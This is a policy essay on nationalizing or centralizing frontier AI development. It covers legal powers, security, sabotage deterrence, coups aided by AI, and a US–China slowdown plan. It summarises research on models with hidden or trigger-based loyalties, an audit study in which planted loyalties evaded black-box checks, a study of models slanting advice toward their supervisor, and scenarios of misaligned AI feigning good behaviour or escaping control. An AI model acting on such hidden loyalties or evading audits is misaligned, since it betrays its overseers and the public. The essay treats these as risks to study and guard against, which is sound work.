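A president might not need to seize anything. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes that the act also covers the distribution of materials, services and facilities. If the government claimed enough chips and data-centre capacity for its own project, nobody else could train a frontier model. Read literally, the act seems to allow this, but she says it is disputed whether the plan is feasible, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts. The president would first have to find that the chips were scarce and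 essential to defence, and that the government could not meet its needs otherwise without seriously disrupting the civilian market.

A bill before the U.S. Congress, H.R. 7688, would limit such control over the civilian market to one year, with one possible 180-day extension. Eighteen months could be decisive if superintelligence were close, but it wouldn't be enough for a permanent monopoly. Most of the act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them. The Congressional Research Service gave the latest expiry date as 30 September 2026, and the powers lapsed for several weeks in late 2025.

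Lawyers disagreed about the act in February, when the Pentagon threatened to use it to make Anthropic drop its restrictions on military use. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that whether the act applies depends on what the government demands, and that the law's ambiguities help both sides. An order for the existing version of Claude is easier to defend than an order to retrain it. Commerce Department rules let a supplier refuse a priority order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer that won't accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its restrictions were regular terms, and the government could have replied that a limit on how an army uses a product is not a term of sale.

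The lawyers Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) called the threat probably the most expansive attempt at government AI regulation in American history, because it would have made a company redesign its safeguards. Experts told the Associated Press that this use of the law would be unprecedented. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Congress had not passed the law to help officials "extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the threat, so no court settled the question. An order to build superintelligence would be even harder to defend, since no company supplies superintelligence.

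### Computers, clearances, staff and money

Legal authority over chips is useful only if officials know where the chips are. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that sellers of advanced chips obtain licences that name each buyer, and that owners report every resale or move. It also proposes that firmware, the software built into a chip, check the chip's location and block training without permission. These controls are meant to keep chips from smugglers and terrorists, but a government could also use them at home to stop private companies from training frontier models while letting them continue to serve customers.

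Hendrycks and colleagues think that firmware updates could add these functions to existing chips. According to a RAND study that Hastings-Woodhouse cites, hardware controls will take several years to develop and deploy. Until then, the government would have to rely on purchase records, inspections and the cooperation of a few large cloud companies. A company could still hide a training run among its ordinary work, so inspectors would need access to its logs as well as its buildings.

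Security clearances would slow the project down. The government normally gives them only to citizens, and many leading AI researchers are foreigners. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a large fraction of the staff of a Manhattan Project for AI would have to be Chinese nationals. Officials could exclude them and lose essential people, or make exceptions and accept more risk of espionage. The original Manhattan Project made exceptions for many refugees from Europe. Some were indispensable, but Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team, gave the Soviet Union detailed designs of the bomb. Companies would need facility clearances too. Anthropic's took 18 months, so a company that applied now would not have one until 2028.

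The government can compel a company to accept a contract much more easily than it can make a researcher stay. Civil-service salaries are a small fraction of what frontier developers pay, and much of that pay comes in shares whose value might collapse if a project took over the company's best work. A merged project would be easier to staff than a state laboratory because the government could keep researchers on company payrolls and promise to compensate them for lost shares. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, used a similar arrangement, with the University of California as the formal employer.

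Such a project would also cost far more than the Manhattan Project did. Hendrycks and colleagues put the original at 0.4% of American GDP, which today would be about $120 billion a year. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent roughly $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, much of it on AI data centres, and planned to spend considerably more in 2026. A new state laboratory with $120 billion a year would therefore have less to spend than the companies it was meant to replace. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because companies also use those data centres to serve customers. Still, the government could reach the frontier quickly only by using the companies' existing computers, and it could limit the cost by letting the companies keep selling AI products.

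### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The United States has once before nationalized a technology because it seemed too dangerous for private hands. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave it ownership of all fissionable material and nearly all the plants that could produce it. Nobody could patent an invention useful only for atomic weapons. The act also imposed secrecy by default on information about atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material and its use for power, no matter who discovered it, so a physicist working alone at home could have an idea that was illegal to publish. The rules stopped the United States from sharing this information with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb.

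The monopoly on weapons ended after only three years, in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb built with help from Fuchs. Civilian nuclear power then gave Congress a reason to relax the rules, though weapons remained under state control throughout. From 1954, private companies could own reactors under licence, and from 1964 they could own the fuel. In 1974 Congress divided the commission because it had been both promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety.

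Frontier AI differs from atomic energy in 1946 in several ways. The government already owned the atomic industry because it had paid for it, so it had few shareholders to compensate. If Sanders's fund would be worth $7 trillion, the AI companies it covers are worth about $14 trillion, roughly twice what the federal government spends in a year. Businesses, hospitals and the government itself now depend on AI models, whereas few civilians used atomic energy in 1946. A secrecy law could protect only new discoveries, because companies and universities have already published much of the basic research and anyone can download capable models, including Chinese ones.

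Enforcement would be harder as well. An inspector can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, and reactor fuel needs much less enrichment than a bomb. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that an inspector in a data centre would find no physical trace of which computations had run there. The comparison works best for chips, which are scarce and hard to make, like enriched uranium, and whose supply a few companies control. A modern version of the act would therefore probably have to nationalize or license large-scale computing power instead of knowledge.

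### Security, speed and scrutiny

Supporters of a national project argue first that companies can't protect their models from foreign governments. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a spy needs only an unknown flaw in the iPhone or the messaging program Slack to watch most companies' AI projects. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that RAND found it may be impossible, without government help, to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. A national project could keep its computers off the internet, vet its staff and call on counterintelligence agencies. But the threat of theft is a better argument for strict security rules than for a monopoly, because the US government can give companies much of this help without merging them, and a single site would let a successful spy steal everything at once.

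The argument about competition is stronger. Anthropic's safety policy has long allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a less careful rival gets ahead. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a single project could set one threshold for pausing without worrying that another American company would continue. Suppose three American developers are within six weeks of one another and a year ahead of China. The leader could delay for at most six weeks before another overtook it, while a merged project could spend several months on safety and still be first.

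Officials would have to want to use the lead that way and know how large it was. The 2024 commission wanted its project to race. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that Western observers have often overestimated Chinese progress in AI, and that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed false estimates of German and Soviet progress for their lack of caution. A law that set the same pause threshold for every company could also end the domestic race, if a regulator could enforce it during training.

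R Street expects a national project to stifle innovation, because officials would decide which firms and technical approaches deserve support. This matters less to a government that wants slower progress, but it could also harm safety research. If every laboratory had to use the same method for controlling its models, and the method had a hidden flaw, no competitor would be working on an alternative. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes reducing this risk by giving each promising approach to a separate team within the project.

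Secrecy would be harder to fix. Outsiders now learn about dangerous behaviour from company reports, METR's investigations, journalists and lawsuits. A classified project could cut off all these sources, and researchers who spoke publicly might go to prison. Congress could give cleared inspectors full access and create a special committee, as it did for atomic energy in 1946. That committee was powerful and well informed, but it became one of nuclear power's main promoters. Members who had helped launch an AI project might also be reluctant to admit that it was dangerous.

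A national project would also take direction from politicians. The Pentagon had to threaten Anthropic over its limits on Claude, but it could instruct a laboratory it controlled. Supporters can again point out that voters elect the president, but a monopoly on superintelligence might help a president avoid future elections.

### Sabotage as deterrence

Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They oppose a Manhattan Project because they expect other countries to attack it. They argue that if the United States built superintelligence and lost control of it, everyone would be in danger, and if it kept control, it could dominate China and Russia. Either outcome would threaten the survival of those countries, so both would have reason to sabotage the project before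 it finished.

Sabotage would also be fairly easy. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly serious steps:

1. Spies find out what the project is doing.
2. Agents or hackers secretly damage training data, models or chips, so that the finished system performs badly.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy these sites.
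5. The attacker threatens targets unrelated to AI.

A project could put its data centres underground, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as normal construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. A rival could also attack during construction. They conclude that any state that bids for dominance must expect another to disable its project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking because each could destroy the other. MAIM could delay superintelligence and so reduce the risk of losing control of it.

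They don't think this stalemate would maintain itself. Governments would need to make clear which projects they would attack, improve their ability to sabotage them without bombs, and build data centres away from cities. They should also allow inspections, so that rivals could tell a dangerous project from a data centre that serves ordinary customers. Perhaps AI systems could do the inspections and report only whether a site complied, to protect its secrets.

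Critics such as the forecaster Peter Wildeford answer that nuclear deterrence depends on clear red lines, which AI lacks. Everyone can tell whether a missile has landed, but experts disagree even about how fast Anthropic's models are improving. A government could start a war by attacking a harmless project, or wait for certainty and act too late. MAIM also requires a state to strike first on the basis of a prediction, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack.

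Covert sabotage has a further weakness as a deterrent. A threat works only if the other side knows about it, but a hacker who reveals a way into a data centre gives its owner a chance to close it. Successful sabotage might also delay a project by only a few months and teach its owner to spread the work across hidden sites. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to announce their general readiness to attack without revealing the methods, but a rival might not believe a threat it could not check.

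The theory also doesn't clearly favour private development over a national project. Hendrycks and colleagues write that large companies are already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects". If China fears American superintelligence, it has reason to sabotage a private company that is about to build it. A government project would probably increase the danger, because it would signal that the United States was seeking dominance and might gather the staff and chips at one site that satellites can see. *The Manhattan Trap* argues for similar reasons that an American project could provoke the war it was meant to prevent. The United States could partly reassure its rivals by opening the project to inspection, but this would reveal some of its secrets.

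### Rules for a safer project

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a national project less dangerous if a government decides to build one, without arguing for or against building it. Her main answer is that the project must be able to stop. Any technical employee who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could halt a training run through a designated colleague, who would not interact with the model so that it could not persuade them to let the run continue. The employee would then have about an hour to justify the halt in writing, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. She borrows the idea from Toyota, whose assembly workers can stop the production line when they see a fault. The president could also order a halt.

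A supermajority of a board would have to approve progress at four points: before the first stage of training, before later training, before the project used a model in its own work, and whenever the model received access to more systems or computing power. Each time, researchers would have to present a safety case for the next step. The requirement to approve internal use would fill the most important gap in the disclosure laws and in most of the bills in Congress.

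The board would consist mainly of civilian technical experts, and Congress would make its decisions binding. Hastings-Woodhouse contrasts this with the Interim Committee of 1945, which advised the president on atomic energy. Four physicists advised that committee, but they were not full members and their recommendations were not binding. She would also separate the people who estimate the project's risks from those who manage them. The analysts who track China would be separate from the researchers building the AI, because the researchers might exaggerate China's progress to justify going faster.

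The project's researchers would report dangerous capabilities every few months, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever one appeared unexpectedly. Urgent warnings would go straight to the president, through a system modelled on one that cut the delivery time of critical intelligence from nine and a half hours to less than one. The project would also limit how much AI systems could speed up its research. If they made it 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review the results. A separate team, perhaps at a national laboratory, would develop ways to verify an international agreement in case the government decided to stop racing.

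Hastings-Woodhouse says that nobody yet knows how to write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's. A project that followed her rules would therefore probably have to pause before it reached superintelligence. She accepts this, but a government that had merged its AI companies to beat China might not. It could lower the standard of evidence or decide that losing the race was more dangerous than continuing without a complete safety case.

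The board's independence would also depend on the president, who would appoint its members. Hastings-Woodhouse models the board partly on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members serve fixed terms so that they can make unpopular decisions about safety. In June 2025 Trump dismissed a commissioner whose term had not ended. If a president could also dismiss AI board members who voted to stop a training run, the board could delay the project only as long as the president allowed.

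## Would one government project concentrate power?

If a national project produced superintelligence, whoever directed it might gain more influence than any official or executive has ever had. Critics think this danger outweighs the project's benefits. Supporters answer that private development would give the same influence to unelected executives.

### Why rulers need other people

A president who ignores an election result needs soldiers to hold the streets, police to arrest opponents and officials to keep the government running, and any of them can refuse. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the soldiers moved slowly, and legislators voted down the decree within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office four months later, it partly credited the soldiers' half-hearted obedience for the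 quick vote. Executives depend on their staff too. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse.

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that even dictators rely on human supporters who can abandon them, but a ruler whose army, police and civil service consisted of obedient AI systems would not. Such a regime might also last longer, because human supporters change their minds, retire and die, whereas the regime could store a copy of a loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies.

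### Three routes to a seizure of power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research nonprofit Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could help a small group take over a country.

A single government project could concentrate power partly because its leaders might be the only people able to use its best model. They could run many copies of it to plan a coup, hack government systems or design weapons. Courts, legislators and journalists would have only weaker AI to help them understand what was happening or defend themselves.

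Another risk is AI that is openly loyal to one person. If AI systems replaced soldiers and officials, a head of state could insist that they obey the top of the chain of command, and nobody below could then refuse an illegal order. Davidson and colleagues note that some past coups needed only a few battalions, so a plotter might need to automate only part of the army.

A mild form of this loyalty may appear without anyone asking for it. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight AI models how much a fictional company should spend on investments such as research. They told each model to be objective and said it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. In some trials the company was $30,000 short of the profit target for the chief executive's $250,000 bonus, and in others it was already above the target. Models reporting to the chief executive recommended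 cutting 8.1 percentage points more of the budget when the bonus was at risk than when it was not, compared with 4.3 points more for models reporting to the auditor. That 3.8-point difference could be due to chance. A follow-up gave clearer evidence, with models responding more strongly when the bonus belonged to their own supervisor than when it belonged to another executive (12.2 points compared with 4.2). Three of the eight models showed no significant tendency to help the chief executive. A slight bias in business advice is a long way from obeying an illegal order, but the models usually presented the advice as being in the company's interest.

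The third route is a hidden loyalty that AI auditors could look for. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, warn that it could serve a company executive or a hostile state. According to Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, such loyalties vary in how widely they activate and how freely the model acts. They range from a model that waits for a chosen trigger and then takes a fixed action to one that constantly judges for itself when and how to help. Kwon and colleagues also report that one deployed frontier model systematically consulted a particular person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, though this would be a secret loyalty only if someone had intended it.

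These routes can reinforce one another. For example, someone with exclusive access to a model that helps train its successors could use it to pass a hidden loyalty from each model to the next, and the army could eventually buy a model with that loyalty.

### The argument against a single project

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) sets out why merging Western developers might make a seizure of power easier. The argument has five steps:

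1. A single project would have no Western competitor with the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct.
2. It would have less reason to sell its best AI widely, because it wouldn't need to win customers from anyone. Everyone else would then be weaker by comparison.
3. It would be closer to the government. There is only one president, who can supervise one project more closely than five, so the country would have fewer independent centres of power.
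4. A small group would find it easier to seize power under these conditions.
5. The gains in safety would probably not make up for this.

Forethought concludes that centralization is "probably net bad" but calls the question very unclear, and describes the analysis as a rough research note.

### How much rivals help

More developers also means more leaders who might try to seize power. If each leader independently has a 5% chance of trying, the chance that at least one tries is 5% with one project and about 19% (1 − 0.95⁴) with four. Four projects are then safer only if having rivals makes each attempt almost three-quarters less likely to succeed.

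Rival companies could plausibly have that much effect. If one company's model turned out to have a hidden loyalty, Congress and the armed forces could switch to another company's model and use it to investigate. Engineers who refused an improper order could find work elsewhere. But rivals can test only the models a company sells, not those it keeps for its own research. Chinese developers would still compete with a single American project, but few Americans would believe them if they accused the project of plotting a coup.

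The claim that competition spreads access is weaker. Anthropic kept several of its 2026 models to itself and offered Mythos 5 only to selected organisations. Access matters most when a company is close to an intelligence explosion, but competition may spread it least then, because the company might gain more by using its best model for research than by selling it.

A single project could also be designed to share access to its models. Forethought suggests limiting the project to the first stage of training and to safety testing. It would have to give several private companies access to models close to its best, and they would adapt and sell them. The law could also bar the project from lobbying, advertising or investing in the media. But a government can repeal such rules, whereas companies have a reason to keep selling good products because they would otherwise lose customers.

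### Are governments better checked than companies?

One argument for public control is that a few private companies now make the decisions about AI. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that it can't be left to "oligarchs". In *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, Sharma and Monalisa point out that competing companies decide how fast to proceed, whereas voters can remove a government and citizens can challenge its laws. Daniel Kokotajlo, quoted in *The Few Dominating AI Could Wield Insane Concentration Of Power, Researcher Warns* (Burg and Jekielek, 2026), says that even if companies kept control of superintelligence, the result would be "the most insane concentration of power in a tiny group of people" in history.

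Internal checks on executives can be weak. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. A company could also gain lasting influence without a coup. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a company with a temporary lead could buy up scarce minerals and power-generation sites, file huge numbers of patents, and shape regulation in its favour. They also think that a company at the frontier might eventually be able to build an automated army very quickly.

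A private company that tried to take over the country today would have to defeat the state, while a president who directed a national project would already command the army, prosecutors and intelligence agencies. The project would also give the president technology that could make the people in those roles unnecessary. Elections are a slow check, because an intelligence explosion that took six months could begin and end between two of them. Courts act faster, but they usually need someone to bring a case, and they depend on the executive to carry out their orders.

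Governments face stronger checks than companies in ordinary times, but they are more dangerous if those checks fail. The dispute over Claude's limits on military use shows that private ownership doesn't stop governments from intervening. A government can pressure several companies at once, but it has to win each dispute separately and risks a public lawsuit each time.

The claim that only the state can restrain the companies is mostly right, but it doesn't follow that the state should own or merge them. Kokotajlo himself wants the government to make the largest companies slow down and move resources from automating AI research to serving customers and doing medical research. The state can act as an outside check on companies it regulates, but it would have to check itself if it owned the only developer.

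Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* draws on the history of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). In 1921 Henry Ford bid for government factories on the Tennessee River and a lease on the dam being built there, promising cheap fertiliser and a city with a million jobs. Congress turned him down and later created the TVA to run dams and sell electricity. The TVA kept an important resource out of one businessman's hands, but private utilities continued to supply most of the country, so it is a better precedent for a public AI laboratory that competes with private ones than for a monopoly. Kim also mentions golden shares, which would give the government a veto when public safety was threatened without making it the owner.

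### Could several companies become one?

Keeping several companies does little good if one of them leaves the rest behind. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes a simple model of how this could happen in an economy. Suppose growth keeps accelerating, so that a group's economy at time t has size e^(t²), and the leader is one unit of time ahead. The leader is then larger by a factor of

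e^((t+1)²) / e^(t²) = e^(2t+1).

Suppose two groups each grow as e^(t²), but one is a unit of time ahead. The leader is about 20 times as large as the other group when the latter is at t = 1, and about 150 times as large when it is at t = 2. With ordinary exponential growth, e^t, the leader would stay about 2.7 times as large. If AI research sped up in a similar way, soon nobody might be able to check a company that was three months ahead.

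This may not happen. Progress could slow when researchers run short of computing power for experiments, and rivals could copy or steal the leader's methods. The rising cost of training also doesn't have to leave only one developer. Forethought argues that if revenue is more than double the cost, there is room for at least two.

Forethought also proposes ways to stop a leading developer from getting too far ahead. Outsiders could oversee how it trains and uses its models, to stop it from seeking influence illegitimately. The law could require it to offer cheap access to models close to its best. It could also have to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) used for its best. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that effective compute for the first stage of training was growing more than tenfold a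 year. At that rate, the models on sale would be at most about a year behind. If research sped up, that lag would shrink, because the rule fixes the gap in compute rather than time. But each sale would also give another developer a powerful model that it could misuse or fail to protect.

Most of these measures require the state to decide who gets to use a model, and disclosure laws don't give it that power. If policy stopped at disclosure and an intelligence explosion followed, the country could end up with one dominant company that voters didn't control. The case for having several developers is therefore much stronger when the government can also enforce limits on the leading one.

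### When safety outweighs the danger of a coup

The last step of Forethought's argument depends on how likely an AI takeover is. Suppose that merging the companies into a single project would cut that risk by a quarter, by ending the race between them, but would add three percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. Someone who thinks the chance of an AI takeover is 40% should favour the merger, because it would remove ten points of risk and add three. Someone who thinks the chance is 8% should oppose it, because it would remove only two. Forethought's researchers put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, so readers who think it is much higher could accept the rest of the argument and still want a single project.

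Forethought also doubts that a merger would reduce the risk much. Regulation could slow the race between American companies, and China might respond to a merger by speeding up. The case for a single project is stronger if the government can't regulate companies well. But a government that regulates badly may also run a project badly, which is one reason Forethought would rather improve both arrangements than push for one.

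### Remedies for either arrangement

Several safeguards could make it harder to seize power, whether a company or the government builds the AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends versions of most of them.

Congress and the courts could have access to the best models as soon as the president or a company's executives do. A congressional committee could then use equally capable AI to examine a budget or search for illegal orders. The committee's copy would have to run on computers that the project's leaders didn't control. Someone independent would also have to test it, because a model secretly trained to favor a person or group might give the committee misleading answers.

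Developers could publish the rules their models follow, as Dean Ball and Kokotajlo proposed in 2024. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. Publishing a rule lets outsiders test whether the model follows it and makes it riskier for the developer to change the rule quietly. A rule like Claude's also gives AI systems something like a soldier's duty to refuse illegal orders. But the appeals court's ruling against Anthropic may discourage developers from including such rules in models they sell to the military.

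Auditors could look for hidden loyalties. Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted one in small models for *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. Auditors who could only question the models mostly missed it, but checks of the training data found it. These audits also matter for foreign policy because, according to *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a state that subverted a widely used American model could gain substantial leverage while the United States remained largely unaware. A single project would probably be better guarded, but if it failed, the government might have no other model to use.

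Split authority means that no one person can change a model or give it new powers. In American nuclear missile crews, for example, one officer can't launch alone. For AI, one person could propose a change to training, and a second person with a different boss would have to approve it. The army could also buy from several developers, so that a hidden loyalty in one developer's models wouldn't affect all its systems.

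Finally, staff need a safe way to report an improper order to someone its author can't dismiss.

| Remedy | Transparency or direct intervention? | What changes if the project is secret |
|---|---|---|
| Access for Congress and the courts | Direct intervention, because the state decides who can use the model | Their staff need security clearances |
| Published rules for models | Transparency if the law requires only publication, intervention if it dictates the rules | The rules can stay public, but outsiders can't test the model |
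| Audits for hidden loyalties | Transparency, unless failing one blocks the model | Auditors need clearances and can't publish freely |
| Split authority | Direct intervention if the law requires it | Little, provided the second person reports to someone outside the project |
| Whistleblower channels | Transparency | Staff can report only to cleared officials |

Transparency helps people find out about an attempt to concentrate power, but it can't stop one by itself. A law that requires two people to approve every change can stop an attempt even if nobody outside the project knows about it.

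### One order in three settings

The head of a project could tell the training team to make its best model put his instructions above the law and the project's rules, and he could call the change a security update.

If the head of a private company under California's disclosure law ordered staff to train a model to obey him, the engineers who prepared the training data would probably notice first, followed by the staff who test the model. They could refuse, and rival companies would gladly hire them. But the law might not protect them if they reported the order, because its definition of catastrophic risk does not cover a model's obedience to one man. If the company used the model only internally, the public might never hear of the change. If it sold the model, customers and rivals might notice odd behaviour. The board could dismiss the head, and the attorney general could sue if the company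 had lied about its safeguards, but no official could use the disclosure law to stop the training. The country's main protection would be that other companies still had comparable models.

In a secret national project, the same engineers would notice, but they could go to prison for telling a journalist, and no other American laboratory could hire them to do similar work. They could lawfully go to an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee, but that channel can fail when the complaint concerns the president. In August 2019 an intelligence official reported President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress for weeks. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April. If the order to change the model came from the president,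 almost everyone with the authority to stop it would work for him. The model would have no customers who might notice the change, and nobody outside the project would know to challenge it in court.

A project with legislative oversight could do better. Suppose Congress had placed inspectors inside it with access to every training record, and required changes to have a second approval from someone the president could not dismiss. An engineer could report a change to an inspector the same day, and the second approver could block it without a vote or a lawsuit. Congress could then question the project's head in a closed hearing, cut off the project's money or impeach the officials responsible. Those steps take weeks or months, so a change should have to wait for approval rather than continue until Congress objects. The arrangement would still fail if the approver was loyal to the head, or if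 the Supreme Court decided that the president could dismiss the approver.

In all three settings, engineers are the first to notice, and AI may soon do much of their work. Once a model can train its successor without much human help, the head could give the order to the model instead. The last check would be whether the existing model refused, which would depend on rules its developers had trained into it before the head had any reason to change them.

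For this order, a project with strong oversight looks safer than a company subject only to a disclosure law, and a secret project looks the most dangerous. But a project with oversight could become a secret one quite easily. A president could classify its records, replace its inspectors and tell the public that China made this necessary. To do the same with several private companies, he would first have to take control of each one, which would be much harder to do quietly.

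## An agreement between states: AI 2040's Plan A and proposals for a ban

A president who wants to classify AI research, merge the companies or let them race can always cite competition with China as a reason. If both countries agreed to slow down, much of that justification would disappear. The AI Futures Project has a detailed plan for the United States and China to develop AI more slowly and largely in public. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders expect superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone, has drafted a treaty to halt development instead. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to start with a ban in American law.

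### Plans A to D

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which came out in July 2026, is a scenario that its authors recommend but do not predict. In it, AI dominates the presidential election of 2028, and the winner has to choose a strategy. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, described the main options in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*:

- Plan D, for "default" or "do nothing". Companies race through an intelligence explosion, and the government puts their AI to work in the military and in weapons development to stay ahead of China.
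- Plan C, or "burn the lead". The United States regulates its companies, but only as much as its lead over China allows, which slows them by a few months at most.
- Plan B. The United States also tries to hold China back, perhaps by sabotage, so that its lead lasts longer.
- Plan A. The two countries make a deal that each can verify, which gives them years.

The scenario also includes Plan S, in which governments shut down frontier development. In the versions that end in Plans B, C and D, negotiations with China fail because the United States won't let China check US compliance.

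The plans differ most in how much time they leave for safety work. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ranked a similar set by the political will each would need. He allowed ten years for Plan A, one to three years for Plan B, and two to nine months for Plan C, in which a leading company uses its lead to work on safety. Plan D has only a small team inside a company, with limited computing power.

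Kokotajlo thinks a few months would probably not be enough. A model with the wrong goals might behave well until nobody could stop it, so testers could miss the most dangerous faults. Developers might also change their methods several times before they reach superintelligence, and have to halt and restart some training runs each time. Plan B gains time but brings conflict with China, and Plans C and D leave a few companies or officials in control of the best AI.

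He thinks AI is more likely than not to escape human control if the race continues, and puts the chance of catastrophe under Plan A at about 15%. AI 2040 gives something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening. If the alternative carries a 50% risk, raising the chance of Plan A by ten percentage points would reduce the overall risk by 3.5 points. All these figures are guesses. Kokotajlo's median forecast is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. Someone who expects this to happen decades later would have less reason to accept the plan's drawbacks now.

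The AI Futures Project is also less sure that Plan A is better than a shutdown. In an online discussion of the scenario, it conceded that Plan S "might even be better".

### How the deal would work

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, sets out the main steps in *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Only a few companies design or make them, all in the United States, China or places that depend heavily on one of the two.
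2. They find the existing chips, most of which are in data centres too large to hide.
3. They move the chips to licensed sites, where each country's auditors can inspect the other's.
4. They set a ceiling on what AI systems may be able to do, and both raise it at the same rate.

Existing companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek would still train and sell models, and each government would regulate its own companies. In the mid-2030s both countries would pause development once AI was as capable as the best human experts, and use these systems to work on alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend. Because nobody could yet be sure that the systems themselves were aligned, the systems would run in guarded data centres while AI from other companies and countries monitored them. In this scenario superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, but the pause could continue if alignment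 remained unsolved.

Life would change quickly in the scenario. The economy grows by about 85% in 2032–33, after which the governments cap growth at one doubling a year. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid work, and everyone receives a dividend from the AI economy.

The world would build far more computing power while the deal held. Kokotajlo thinks that if the deal collapsed, the race could resume with ten or even a hundred times as much as before, so the intelligence explosion would be faster than the one the deal had prevented. He therefore wants both countries to be able to destroy any computing power added since the deal. Each could hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres, or the United States could build its centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, so that a rival could destroy them without attacking the owner's territory.

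Alexander gives several reasons for not going more slowly. Arms-control agreements tend not to last. Russia stopped participating in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. Chips that a government hid at the start would eventually be enough to train a dangerous AI, and better technology would let people train one with less equipment. A longer delay also leaves the world exposed to dangers such as pandemics that advanced AI might help prevent.

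### Four ways to handle research secrets

Plan A separates data centres that do AI research from those that only run approved models for customers. Customers' conversations would mostly stay private. For the research centres, the plan's authors compare four options, with very rough estimates of how much of the progress in algorithms would leak out:

| Option | Who sees what | Estimated leakage | Main cost |
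|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | The public sees nearly all code, methods and experiments | 67% | Secret projects can copy new methods |
| Filtered transparency | American and Chinese auditors see the research, and others see redacted reports | 47% | Outsiders can't properly check the case that a model is safe |
| Algorithmic security | Only researchers and auditors see it, and they can't leave the site or send information out | 14% | Almost nobody outside can oversee the work |
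| Shutdown | Inspectors see the chips, and there is no large-scale research to reveal | None | No new frontier models |

AI 2040 recommends total research transparency. The research centres would keep only model weights and some training data secret, because anyone who stole the weights would have the finished model. Everything else, including the AI systems' written reasoning, would go into a database that anyone could ask to see. The public could also buy computing time inside the centres to run experiments on the newest models.

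To prevent theft, only about 1 megabyte of data a second could leave the centre. People would bid for this capacity, and the data they took out would also appear on a free public site. A thief who won every auction and disguised the data could still take out a 10-terabyte model in under four months. Alexander writes that theft would take decades, but at this rate the model would have to be several hundred terabytes for that to be true. The weights also have to reach the centres that serve customers, so those centres need equally good security.

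### Why publication needs a strong state

Publication could reduce the risk of losing control of AI. Many more researchers could study the newest models and look for flaws in the argument that a model is safe. Governments would depend less on advice from the companies they regulate. Companies would also have less reason to look for dangerous shortcuts. For example, a model that reasons in a form people can't read might be more capable but much harder to monitor. A company might develop one today for fear that a rival will do it first. If all research were public, the company would know whether a rival had started, and it couldn't keep the advantage for itself.

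The same openness would make power harder to concentrate. Other companies and countries could catch up. A developer that secretly trained a model to serve its chief executive would leave a record, and a court could see whether a regulator was treating a company fairly. AI 2040 admits that companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them, and that leading developers and much of the American executive branch would probably oppose the plan.

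Existing disclosure laws let companies decide what to develop, but total research transparency would take many of those decisions away. A government would have to decide which sites may do research, install monitors to record the research, stop companies from moving chips elsewhere, and make them disclose their most valuable secrets. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution, so American companies would probably demand compensation.

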